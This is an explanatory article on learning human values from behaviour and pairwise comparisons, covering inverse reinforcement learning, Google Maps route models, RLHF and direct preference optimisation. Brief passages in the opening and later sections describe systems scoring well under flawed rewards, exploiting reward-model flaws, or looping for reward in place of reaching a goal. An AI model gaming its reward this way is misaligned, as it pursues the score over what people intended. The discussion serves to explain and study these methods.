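# Inferring human values from behaviour and from pairwise comparisons

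## Choices, preferences and values: the terms and the two methods

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies how to learn from people what they want or care about, so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers turned to it because writing the aim down by hand often fails. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, a designer traditionally writes the formula that determines the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard that formula is to write for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and how a system can score well under a flawed formula while doing something nobody intended.

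Two methods of inferring human values have developed in parallel. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an aim that would explain what a person does. The other method uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options, such as two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training large language models, usually relies on such comparisons.

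A commuter with a route-planning assistant on her phone can take a fast route to her office along the main road or a slower one through a park. The assistant can record which way she goes each morning, ask her which of two proposed routes is better, or ask her directly whether time or scenery matters more. Whether these three kinds of data are about the same thing depends on distinctions that people blur in everyday speech.

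### The terms

The commuter is the assistant's principal, the person whose values it should serve. The term comes from economics and law, where a principal appoints an agent to act on her behalf and runs the risk that the agent has other aims. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives the everyday example of a homeowner and her estate agent. A system can have several principals, as a city's traffic app does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) points out that the arrangement is then no longer fully cooperative, because each person pursues her own interest while the system pursues some aggregate of everyone's interests.

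A choice is an action, such as the commuter taking the main road on Tuesday. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Some economists have wanted to define preference by choice, so that taking the main road when the park was available means, by definition, ranking the main road at least as high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the idea to a 1938 proposal by the economist Paul Samuelson and sets out the main objection, which is that choices also depend on beliefs. If the commuter prefers the park but wrongly thinks its gate stays locked until nine, she will still take the main road every morning. No choice could reveal some other preferences, such as her preference for dry mornings over wet ones, because she cannot choose the weather.

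*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, and a judgement, all things considered, in its favour. On the day of an early meeting, the commuter may like the park more but judge the main road to be the better choice. If the assistant asks only "which is better?", she has to decide which of these the question is about.

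A value is something a person considers worth pursuing or respecting and can use to judge options. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give a similar definition in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. In their example, a person looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend wants a place that is open and that allows intimacy. Only intimacy counts as a value, because she wants the restaurant to be open only so that they can meet there.

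Preferences are distinct from values because different values can produce the same preference. Suppose two commuters both prefer the park to the main road, one because she finds it beautiful and the other because she cares about her health and the air there is clean. Their answers to every route question are identical until the city opens a third route, along a handsome avenue full of exhaust fumes. The first commuter may well want it, and the second will not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore call preference a "thin" concept. It covers which option a person ranks higher but not why, and without the reason it is hard to predict how they would rank options they have never encountered.

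A person's past choices can also be a poor guide to what they would want in a new case. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital assistant that answers a teacher's email. The teacher values consistency and has refused thesis extensions before. The assistant extrapolates correctly from those choices and refuses an extension to a student with a family emergency. The teacher would have granted it, because in a case this severe care for the student outweighs consistency.

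Researchers do not agree on one vocabulary. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably. They propose a hierarchy in which values are the most general, goals are the form values take in a particular situation, and preferences are priorities among options and outcomes. They also count priorities among values as preferences, and tie them to a context. On that definition, when the commuter answers that scenery matters more than time, she states a preference between values, and it may hold only for weekday mornings.

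Researchers model what a person wants with a reward function, which gives a number to each step of behaviour. Suppose the commuter's reward is −1 for every minute of travel, plus 0.5 for every minute among trees. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole course of behaviour. The main road takes 20 minutes, so its return is −20. The park route takes 25 minutes, 12 of them among trees, so its return is −25 + 6 = −19. (Researchers usually count later rewards for less, but this makes little difference over half an hour.) A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation, such as "through the park when it is dry, along the main road when it rains".

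The reward function puts the park ahead by one point, but it reduces the commuter's reasons to two weights, and some reasons are hard to reduce this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of wanting to keep a promise. A sum of step-by-step rewards cannot easily express this, because whether a step keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier, and the description of the step would have to include that history.

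### The model of choice behind both methods

People do not always take the option they rank highest. Both methods allow for this with the same formula. If each option has a score (here its return), then

P(option) = exp(β × score of that option) / sum of exp(β × score) over all the options available.

The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of picking the best option approaches 1. In between, she is more likely to make a mistake when the options have similar scores. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution in statistical mechanics with the same form. Many papers call the score "utility" or "value", which can be confused with values in the sense above.

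With two options the formula simplifies to

P(park) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of park − score of main road))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Only the difference between the two scores matters. For the commuter the difference is 1, so she takes the park on about 73 mornings in 100 with β = 1, and on about 95 with β = 3.

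Adding a third option lowers both probabilities but leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a canal path opens with a return of −18. With β = 1, the commuter now takes it about two mornings in three, but she is still 2.7 times as likely to take the park as the main road. Real people break this rule, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had been an orange beside it.

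Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula by supposing we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the formula gives the one that adds the least further information, and a wider margin means a lower β. This is a good argument for using the formula if we know nothing else about how people err, but psychologists do know more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities, all of which push choices in a consistent direction, whereas β describes only random slips.

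The main contribution of Jeon and colleagues is to show that watching and asking fit one scheme. On their account, almost anything a person does in front of a learning system is a choice from a set of options, which they call a reward-rational choice. To interpret it, the system needs the set and a rule that translates each option into a course of behaviour that the reward function can score. When the assistant shows the commuter two routes and asks which is better, the set is explicit and has two members. When it watches her travel, the set is implicit and contains every route she could have taken. The same formula applies in both cases, with a different set of options in the denominator.

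Less obvious signals can also be treated as comparisons. When a person switches a robot off, the robot can interpret this as choosing a future in which it stands still from then on over one in which it carries on.

Once the set of hypotheses is fixed, the assistant learns by updating their probabilities. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the park is one point better for this commuter or that the main road is. With β = 1, a single trip through the park moves the odds to 2.7 to 1 in favour of the park, and three independent trips move them to 20 to 1. With β = 3, one trip is enough to reach 20 to 1. The assumed reliability of the person therefore determines how much each observation counts, and setting β too high will make the assistant too confident after too few observations.

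Jeon and colleagues compare the two kinds of data in a toy world where a robot has to reach a goal without crossing or dirtying a rug. They assume the person chooses perfectly. When she prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, her answer rules out every reward function under which going on the rug is good. The robot learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. When she demonstrates a path herself, she also rules out the reward functions under which the goal is bad, because she could have chosen a path that never reaches it. In further experiments, the robot could request whichever kind of feedback it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

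A choice from a larger set of options is more informative, but only if the learner knows which options the person had. If the canal path is closed for repairs and the assistant does not know, then each morning the commuter goes through the park, the assistant will lower its estimate of how much she likes the canal. Comparisons avoid this risk because the assistant presents the two options. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, comparisons are also easier to give than demonstrations, do not require the person to perform the task well, and concern the behaviour she wants from a machine, which often differs from her own. For example, a fast driver may want a cautious robot taxi.

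The assistant's direct question, whether time or scenery matters more, is harder to place in this scheme. The two possible answers form an explicit set, as in any comparison, but they don't specify how the commuter would behave. "Scenery" might mean that the commuter would accept five extra minutes for a park, or fifty, or would consider scenery only when two routes take equally long. Until someone supplies a rule for translating the answer into behaviour, the formula has nothing to score.

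### Three ways to be wrong about the commuter

Suppose the assistant has recorded a year of the commuter's mornings and a thousand of their answers, and its model of the commuter is still wrong. There are three possible explanations, each with a different remedy.

One problem is that several reward functions fit the data equally well. A commuter who always goes through the park might love trees or hate traffic. If every park route is also quiet, observing another year of the same commute will not show which. The problem concerns what a given kind of data could determine in principle, even if the data were unlimited and free of error.

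Another is that her choices or answers are unreliable evidence of what she prefers. She may take the main road out of habit, misread the map on the screen, or say "the park" because it was the first route shown. Better questions can reduce such errors, and a better model of how people err can correct for some of them.

The remaining explanation is that the assistant has inferred her preferences correctly, but they are a poor guide to her values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to what people can get). In its example, a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing her values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, adds that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people have faced, which is a problem for a system that will face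 new ones. Measuring the same preferences more precisely does not help.

Research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, has mostly overlooked this last problem. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on the subject against a fixed list of questions. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences in place of values, while 9% took principles as the basis. They also found that 79% neither defined nor described what "values" meant, and that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, in which a system pursues the highest total score.

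Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers published from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about training systems on human feedback. As they acknowledge, maximising a learned score is part of that technique, so the 87% is nearly a consequence of how they chose the sample. Pairs of their readers agreed about 86% of the time on preferences versus principles, but only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is not much above chance when most papers get the same answer. The 82% is therefore the firmer of the two main findings, though it describes work that grew out of learning from human feedback better than it describes alignment research as a whole.

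Still, McKinlay and colleagues had noticed the same blurring of terms in a sample they collected differently, through keyword searches of a general database of research papers. RLHF itself may encourage this blurring. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. Whether the commuter picks the park because she has promised herself to live more healthily or because the sun is out, the assistant records only that she chose the park over the main road.

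## How values are inferred from the choices people make

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists inferred preferences from recorded choices long before AI systems did. Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal, the origin of revealed preference theory, needed only purchases and prices. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson also required that she not buy the second basket on another occasion when she could have afforded the first. An economist with her receipts can check this consistency condition and, if she meets it, begin to rank the baskets.

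Each time the commuter goes through the park, the method ranks the park above the main road, but her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. If she takes the park on Monday and the main road on Tuesday, with both open, her choices violate the consistency condition and the method can no longer rank the two routes.

Random utility models, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, use this kind of inconsistency to infer how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Each option's score has one part that the economist can describe and another that only the chooser knows, such as how tired she is that morning. If the hidden parts follow an extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing each option has the same exponential form as in the Boltzmann-rational model. The share of mornings she spends in the park then indicates how much better the park is for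 her. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how later methods in economics and AI grew out of these models or arrived at the same formulas.

Earlier models did not account for how a choice affects the future. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine cost thousands of dollars at once but reduced the risk of breakdowns for years, so one month's costs could not explain his decision. Rust modelled each decision as one step in a plan to keep expected costs low over time, an approach that economists now call dynamic discrete choice.

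Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate how the cost of running an engine rises with its mileage. That cost includes the goodwill that Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down, which does not appear in any ledger. Rust could not separate this loss from ordinary maintenance because he had no data on maintenance costs or breakdowns. The raw figures illustrate the reasoning. Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on the newer buses and $7,500 on those from 1975, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust took this to mean that their running costs rose faster. He called his task the "inverse" problem because engineers normally start from the costs and work out the best replacement strategy.

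*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought to AI the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It also proposed a new use for the inferred function, which was to have an artificial agent act on it. A copied policy covers only the situations in which the person was observed, whereas an agent with a reward function can work out what to do in others. The paper's algorithms assume that the observed behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions fit that assumption, including one that is zero everywhere, so the algorithms choose the one under which the observed behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives. This ambiguity may not matter if the agent only has to do the expert's job. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured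 by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function.

Real behaviour is rarely optimal under any simple reward function, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) returned to a probabilistic model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assign a probability to every possible route so that the average miles of interstate and number of left turns per trip match those of the observed drivers. Many assignments satisfy this condition, and they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no route more than the averages require. The result is the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1, applied to whole routes.

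Rawat and Rust show that a 2010 refinement of maximum-entropy IRL is nearly identical to Rust's model of Zurcher, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also reduces the two to one set of equations. The fields explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that Zurcher always makes the best choice given everything he knows, which may include things missing from Rust's data, such as an odd engine noise. IRL treats the randomness as part of the behaviour itself.

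### The algorithm

Suppose the assistant describes each stretch of road by a few features, such as how many minutes it takes and whether it runs through a park. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a stretch is the weighted sum of its features. The assistant has to find the weights, and it begins by guessing them.

It then computes the behaviour that the guess predicts. Listing every route is hopeless in a real city, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues work backward from the destination instead. The destination has a value of 0, and the value V of any other junction sums up everything that could follow from it:

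V(junction) = ln of the sum, over all roads leaving it, of exp(reward of the road + V at the road's far end).

The probability that the traveller takes a given road is exp(reward of the road + V at its far end − V at its near end). The assistant uses these probabilities to work forward from the starting point and compute how often the traveller would use each road. From these frequencies it calculates the average number of minutes and the average amount of park that the guess predicts.

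The assistant next compares its prediction with what the commuter did. If she went through the park more often than predicted, it raises the weight on parks. If she spent fewer minutes travelling than predicted, it increases the penalty on travel time. Each adjustment is proportional to the gap between the observed and predicted averages. The assistant then predicts her behaviour again with the new weights, and repeats the process until the averages agree. When the reward is a weighted sum and every turn leads where the map indicates, this procedure cannot get stuck at weights that fit her behaviour less well than the best ones.

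Rust's algorithm for the bus engines has the same structure. For each trial set of costs, it computes the best replacement strategy, calculates how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would be under that strategy, and then tries another set. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir assign a probability to every candidate reward function instead of settling on one, so their method also measures how uncertain the inference is.

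Ziebart and colleagues tested their version on more than 100,000 miles of driving, recorded over 12 weeks from the cabs of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns, trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route based on each road's speed. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route therefore predicts most of what they did, but the learned weights give more detail about their preferences. Travel time was not among the features, so Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights into seconds by assuming that drivers cover interstate miles at 65 miles per hour. On that scale, each additional road segment counted the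 same as 1.4 seconds of extra travel time, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

### Pricing the park in minutes

Suppose the assistant does not know the commuter's weights, and she takes the park route on three mornings out of four even though it takes four minutes longer than the main road. With β = 1, these odds of 3 to 1 mean that the park route's return is higher than the main road's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

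This figure combines two unknown quantities, the value of the park and the cost of four minutes:

value of the park − 4 × cost of a minute = 1.1.

If travel time doesn't matter to her, the park is worth 1.1. If each minute of travel lowers a route's value by 0.1, the park is worth 1.5, the same as 15 minutes of travel. If each minute lowers it by 1, the park is worth 5.1, or about 5 minutes. All three possibilities predict that she takes the park route on three mornings out of four. Another year of the same commute would make the 1.1 more precise, but it would not help separate the value of the park from the value of a minute.

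The assistant needs a choice in which the travel time differs and the park is not involved. On her way to the gym she has two plain routes, one of them two minutes shorter, and she takes the shorter one 73% of the time. The odds are 2.7 to 1, so the difference in return is ln 2.7, or about 1.0, and each extra minute lowers the return by about 0.5. The park is then worth 1.1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.1, or about 6 minutes of travel. If the park route were 6 minutes slower than the main road, she would take the two equally often. If it were 10 minutes slower, she would take the main road on most mornings.

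The guessing procedure gives the same result. With a cost of 0.5 per minute and a value of 0 for the park, it first predicts that she chooses the park on 12% of mornings, far below the observed 75%. Raising the park's value to 2 increases the prediction to 50%, and raising it to 4 overshoots, at 88%. A value of 3.1 gives the observed 75%.

The estimate that the park is worth 6 minutes to her is more trustworthy than the estimate that its value is 3.1. If her true β is 2 rather than 1, every value in the calculation halves, so their ratio stays the same. This holds only if she is equally reliable in both choices. Suppose she is half asleep when she picks the gym route, so that β is 0.5 for that choice but still 1 for the commute. Each extra minute then lowers a route's value by 1.0 and the park is worth 5.1, which is equivalent to 5 minutes rather than 6.

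### What the assistant has to know or assume

The calculation relied on the two percentages and on assumptions about which options the commuter had, what she believed about them, how far ahead she was thinking and how she makes mistakes.

Even with an accurate map, the assistant can infer different preferences from the same mornings, depending on whether it assumes she picks a whole route at home or decides at each junction. Suppose the park path forks just inside the gate into two equally pleasant branches, and she takes the main road on half her mornings and each branch on a quarter. In the model of Ziebart and colleagues, she chooses among whole routes. The main road is twice as likely as either branch, so it must be better by ln 2, which at 0.5 per minute is worth about 1.4 minutes. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, she chooses at each junction according to the best route beyond it. Since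 she splits evenly between the road and the park at the gate, the assistant concludes that she is indifferent between them.

Her beliefs matter because she chooses between the routes as she imagines them. If she thinks the park adds only one minute, taking that route three mornings in four still implies that she values the park, but at 1.6, or about 3 minutes instead of 6. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Some newer algorithms learn directly from recorded behaviour without an explicit model of what each action leads to, but Rawat and Rust point out that they make the same assumption implicitly. If the reward is known, researchers can instead infer people's beliefs from their choices. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game,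 and inferred what they believe about their chances with each direction of serve.

Suppose the commuter chooses the park because the cleaner air will benefit her in ten years. An assistant that assumes she thinks only about this morning will conclude that she chose it for the scenery, and will recommend a scenic street even if it is full of exhaust fumes. Researchers usually fix in advance how heavily a person weighs the future, because it is hard to infer from behaviour. Even with ten years of bus records, the evidence that Zurcher gave any weight to the future was borderline by the usual statistical standards. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a replication that corrected discrepancies in the data processing, found essentially the same test results.

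The last assumption is that mistakes are random, the only kind β accounts for. If the commuter takes the main road from habit or always underestimates its traffic, the assistant will conclude that she likes the main road.

### Google Maps

The largest published test of the method examined how people choose routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward for every road segment in Google's worldwide network, which gave about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on another 10 million, all from the same two weeks. Google had recorded these trips, without users' identities, while people navigated with the app. The researchers discarded trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

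Barnes and colleagues compared the learned rewards with a strong baseline, the predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Their main result is a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, meaning agreement with the routes people took. They count a suggested route as correct only if it matches the driven route segment for segment, and the percentages are relative increases in the share of correct routes. That share rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for cars worldwide (a 16% increase) and from 44.8% to 55.6% for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds (24%). Although the paper's abstract uses the phrase "global scale", the two-wheeler result comes from nine metropolitan areas, because no worldwide data were available.

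An exact match is a demanding standard, since one different side street makes a ten-kilometre route wrong. Barnes and colleagues also measured the overlap between the suggested and driven routes, as the share of segments in either route that appear in both. Worldwide, overlap for cars rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, a smaller gain than for exact matches. The improvement seems to have come more from turning near misses into exact matches than from suggesting quite different roads. Barnes (2023) reports in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the rewards produced improvements for users in live experiments, but gives no figures.

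Much of the paper is about making the computation possible. The researchers split the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and merged road segments where a driver has no choice. They also changed how the model assumes drivers plan. Near the route a person drove, it gives every possible continuation a probability, but beyond a set number of steps it assumes the driver takes the best remaining route. With a horizon of ten steps, the model produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, in detail for the next stretch and roughly after that. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because the new method matched 50.3% of car trips in the nine areas and the maximum-entropy method matched 50.1%, a difference that could be chance.

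The choice of reward model made a larger difference. In the same areas, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of car trips. IRL with a simple weighted sum of road features matched 45.5%, and IRL with a small neural network matched 46.3%. When the researchers also gave each road segment its own parameter, the figure rose to 50.3%. These per-segment parameters make up nearly all of the model's 360 million. More than half of the gain over the baseline therefore came from adjustments to particular roads rather than from general tastes, such as a dislike of unpaved surfaces.

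When a model infers drivers' preferences from the routes they choose, some of what it learns reflects errors in the map data instead. One road in Nottingham has a gate that is almost never closed, but Google's map data listed the road as private, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive correction for the gated segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative correction for a segment that the map wrongly listed as drivable. Both corrections improve the routes, but neither shows that drivers like or dislike those roads. The map data was wrong about which roads drivers could use, and the model could only correct for that by changing its estimate of their preferences.

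Route-finding suits inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) unusually well. A driver tells the app where she is going, so the model does not have to infer her goal. The map lists nearly all her options, and a left turn reliably leads to the road on the left. Trips last minutes, so how she weighs the distant future matters less. The same reward function also works for every destination, whereas a directly learned policy would have to cover every combination of location and destination. Google can therefore compute the rewards in advance and use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

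Most importantly, the product only has to predict which routes people will take on the existing roads, and a reward function can do that without correctly describing what they want. Rawat and Rust make the same point about an application of IRL to taxis in Shanghai. They attribute its success to the predictable road network and to its goal of matching observed routes rather than forecasting behaviour under changed conditions.

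Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful filtering, the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. Another reason for caution is that Google collected the trips while people were using navigation. Many of them had a suggested route on the screen, so some of the choices the model learned from may reflect the app's suggestions rather than the users' own preferences.

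## How preferences are learned from pairwise comparisons of outputs

Pairwise comparisons give a designer more control over the evidence than recorded behaviour does, because the designer's own system produces both of the options.

### From two outputs to a trained system

Suppose the commuter's assistant uses a language model to write its route advice. If she makes the same request twice, she may get two different answers, because the model generates each word partly at random. The assistant shows her both and she picks one. Developers collect thousands of such choices, usually by pooling them from many raters.

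They then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The scores should make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, developers minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, which they call the loss:

loss = −(sum over all comparisons of ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

Here r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is the earlier Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives the rater's pick a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If she had picked the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69 per comparison, the same as guessing.

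Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the model had given that choice a lower probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. The reward model can therefore rank answers, but a score of zero has no special meaning.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process could exploit the reward model's flaws, so developers subtract a penalty from the score when the answers become very different from those the language model gave before this stage.

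### Skipping the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the penalty. Let λ be its strength, and let π₀(y) be the probability that the original language model gives answer y to some request. The policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty gives that answer the probability

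π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can be solved for the score:

r(y) = λ ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + λ ln Z.

Z is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. Putting the difference into the loss gives

loss = −(sum over all comparisons of ln σ(λ ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − λ ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))).

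Everything in this formula is a probability that a language model can compute, so developers can minimise the loss by adjusting the language model itself. An answer's score now measures how much more likely training has made it. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the odds that a rater prefers the chosen answer are 4 to 1 with λ = 1, but only 1.15 to 1 with λ = 0.1. With the smaller λ, the language model therefore has to change much more to fit the same choices.

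Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without fitting an explicit reward model. It uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry model as the earlier approach, so any mistake in that model of the rater affects it too. In its original tests, it performed about as well as the existing methods or better, with little tuning. The original paper left open how well it generalises to unfamiliar requests compared with methods that use an explicit reward model.

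### From backflips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the pipeline to Atari games and simulated robots. Non-expert raters compared short clips of the agent's behaviour and gave feedback on about 0.1% of what it did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 bits of feedback, each the answer to one either-or question.

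Researchers next applied preference learning to language models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) lists the early applications, starting with text summarisation in 2019, followed by InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. Raters of these systems compared answers instead of clips, and the developers treated each answer as a single step.

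Developers no longer use comparisons for every task. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct, and training can use that result directly. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, describe human feedback as the method for tasks that are hard to check this way, such as customer service and teaching. For those tasks, developers still use comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model, as they did in 2017, but they no longer need a separate reward model. The rater may also be another AI system.

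### Why developers ask for comparisons

People can often judge how well something is done even when they cannot do it themselves or define what makes it good. Few raters could perform a backflip, and Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how to write a reward function for one. Yet about an hour of feedback was enough to train a system to do one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can still say which is better.

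This advantage shrinks as outputs get longer. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) doubts that people can make enough comparisons between long sequences of behaviour for complex tasks. One remedy he describes is to have an AI system choose and briefly explain why, so that the person only has to agree or disagree.

The designer also decides which questions to ask. If the assistant is 95% sure which of two routes the commuter will pick, her answer will add little information. By a standard measure, p × (1 − p), a comparison with even odds provides about five times as much information as one with odds of 95 to 5. But the assistant may predict even odds either because it has learned that the routes are equally good or because it has no data on them. To separate these cases, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*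 (2019) explains that they asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also chooses the comparison whose answer should reveal most about the reward function, but allows for features the rater ignores. If the commuter looks only at travel times when comparing two routes, her choice is no evidence of how much she values trees. Before presenting the comparison, the method makes an assumption about which features she will attend to, and that assumption can be wrong.

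### What a rater is judging

When raters compare clips, the standard method assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip and tend to pick the one with the higher total. Researchers call this total the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret:

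regret = best possible return from the clip's start − (rewards in the clip + best possible return from its end).

Perfect behaviour has zero regret. Where chance affects the outcome, the formula for regret is adjusted so that a good decision has none even if it turns out badly. Partial return, by contrast, can be high after a poor decision, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win.

In one example, a clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends before the car hits it. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no collision, but the second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

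A smaller example shows why the two models learn different rewards from the same answers. An agent on a grid receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that raters will be evenly split. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, the first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that raters will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

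Suppose they do. A learner that assumes regret can explain their answers with the true reward of −1 per step. A learner that assumes partial return needs the two totals to differ by 4, so it can assign a reward of 0 to each step toward the goal and −2 to each step away. The first reward function describes someone who wants to arrive soon, and the second describes someone who likes moving in a certain direction. Both lead the agent straight to the goal on this grid. If a new wall forces a detour, the first still favours the shortest route, but the second penalises steps that are now necessary because they used to lead away from the goal.

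Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that this holds generally. If raters judge by regret and the learner assumes they judge by partial return, it learns approximately the negative of each step's regret. An agent that maximises the exact negative regret behaves optimally, which may explain why the standard method works despite its doubtful assumption. The danger is that the comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Rewards of 3 for a step toward the goal and 1 for a step away fit the raters' answers as well as 0 and −2, but with rewards of 3 and 1 an agent earns 4 each time it steps forward and back, so it has no reason to reach the goal. Adding clips that continue after the agent reaches the goal, with a reward of 0 from then on, reduces the problem.

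For chatbots, the two readings lead to the same training procedure if developers treat each answer as a single step and look only for the best next answer. The difference matters when developers want to optimise a whole conversation, because they then need to know whether the scores are rewards that can be added up.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having online participants compare clips from a delivery game. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for each move. Participants first learned these amounts and practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

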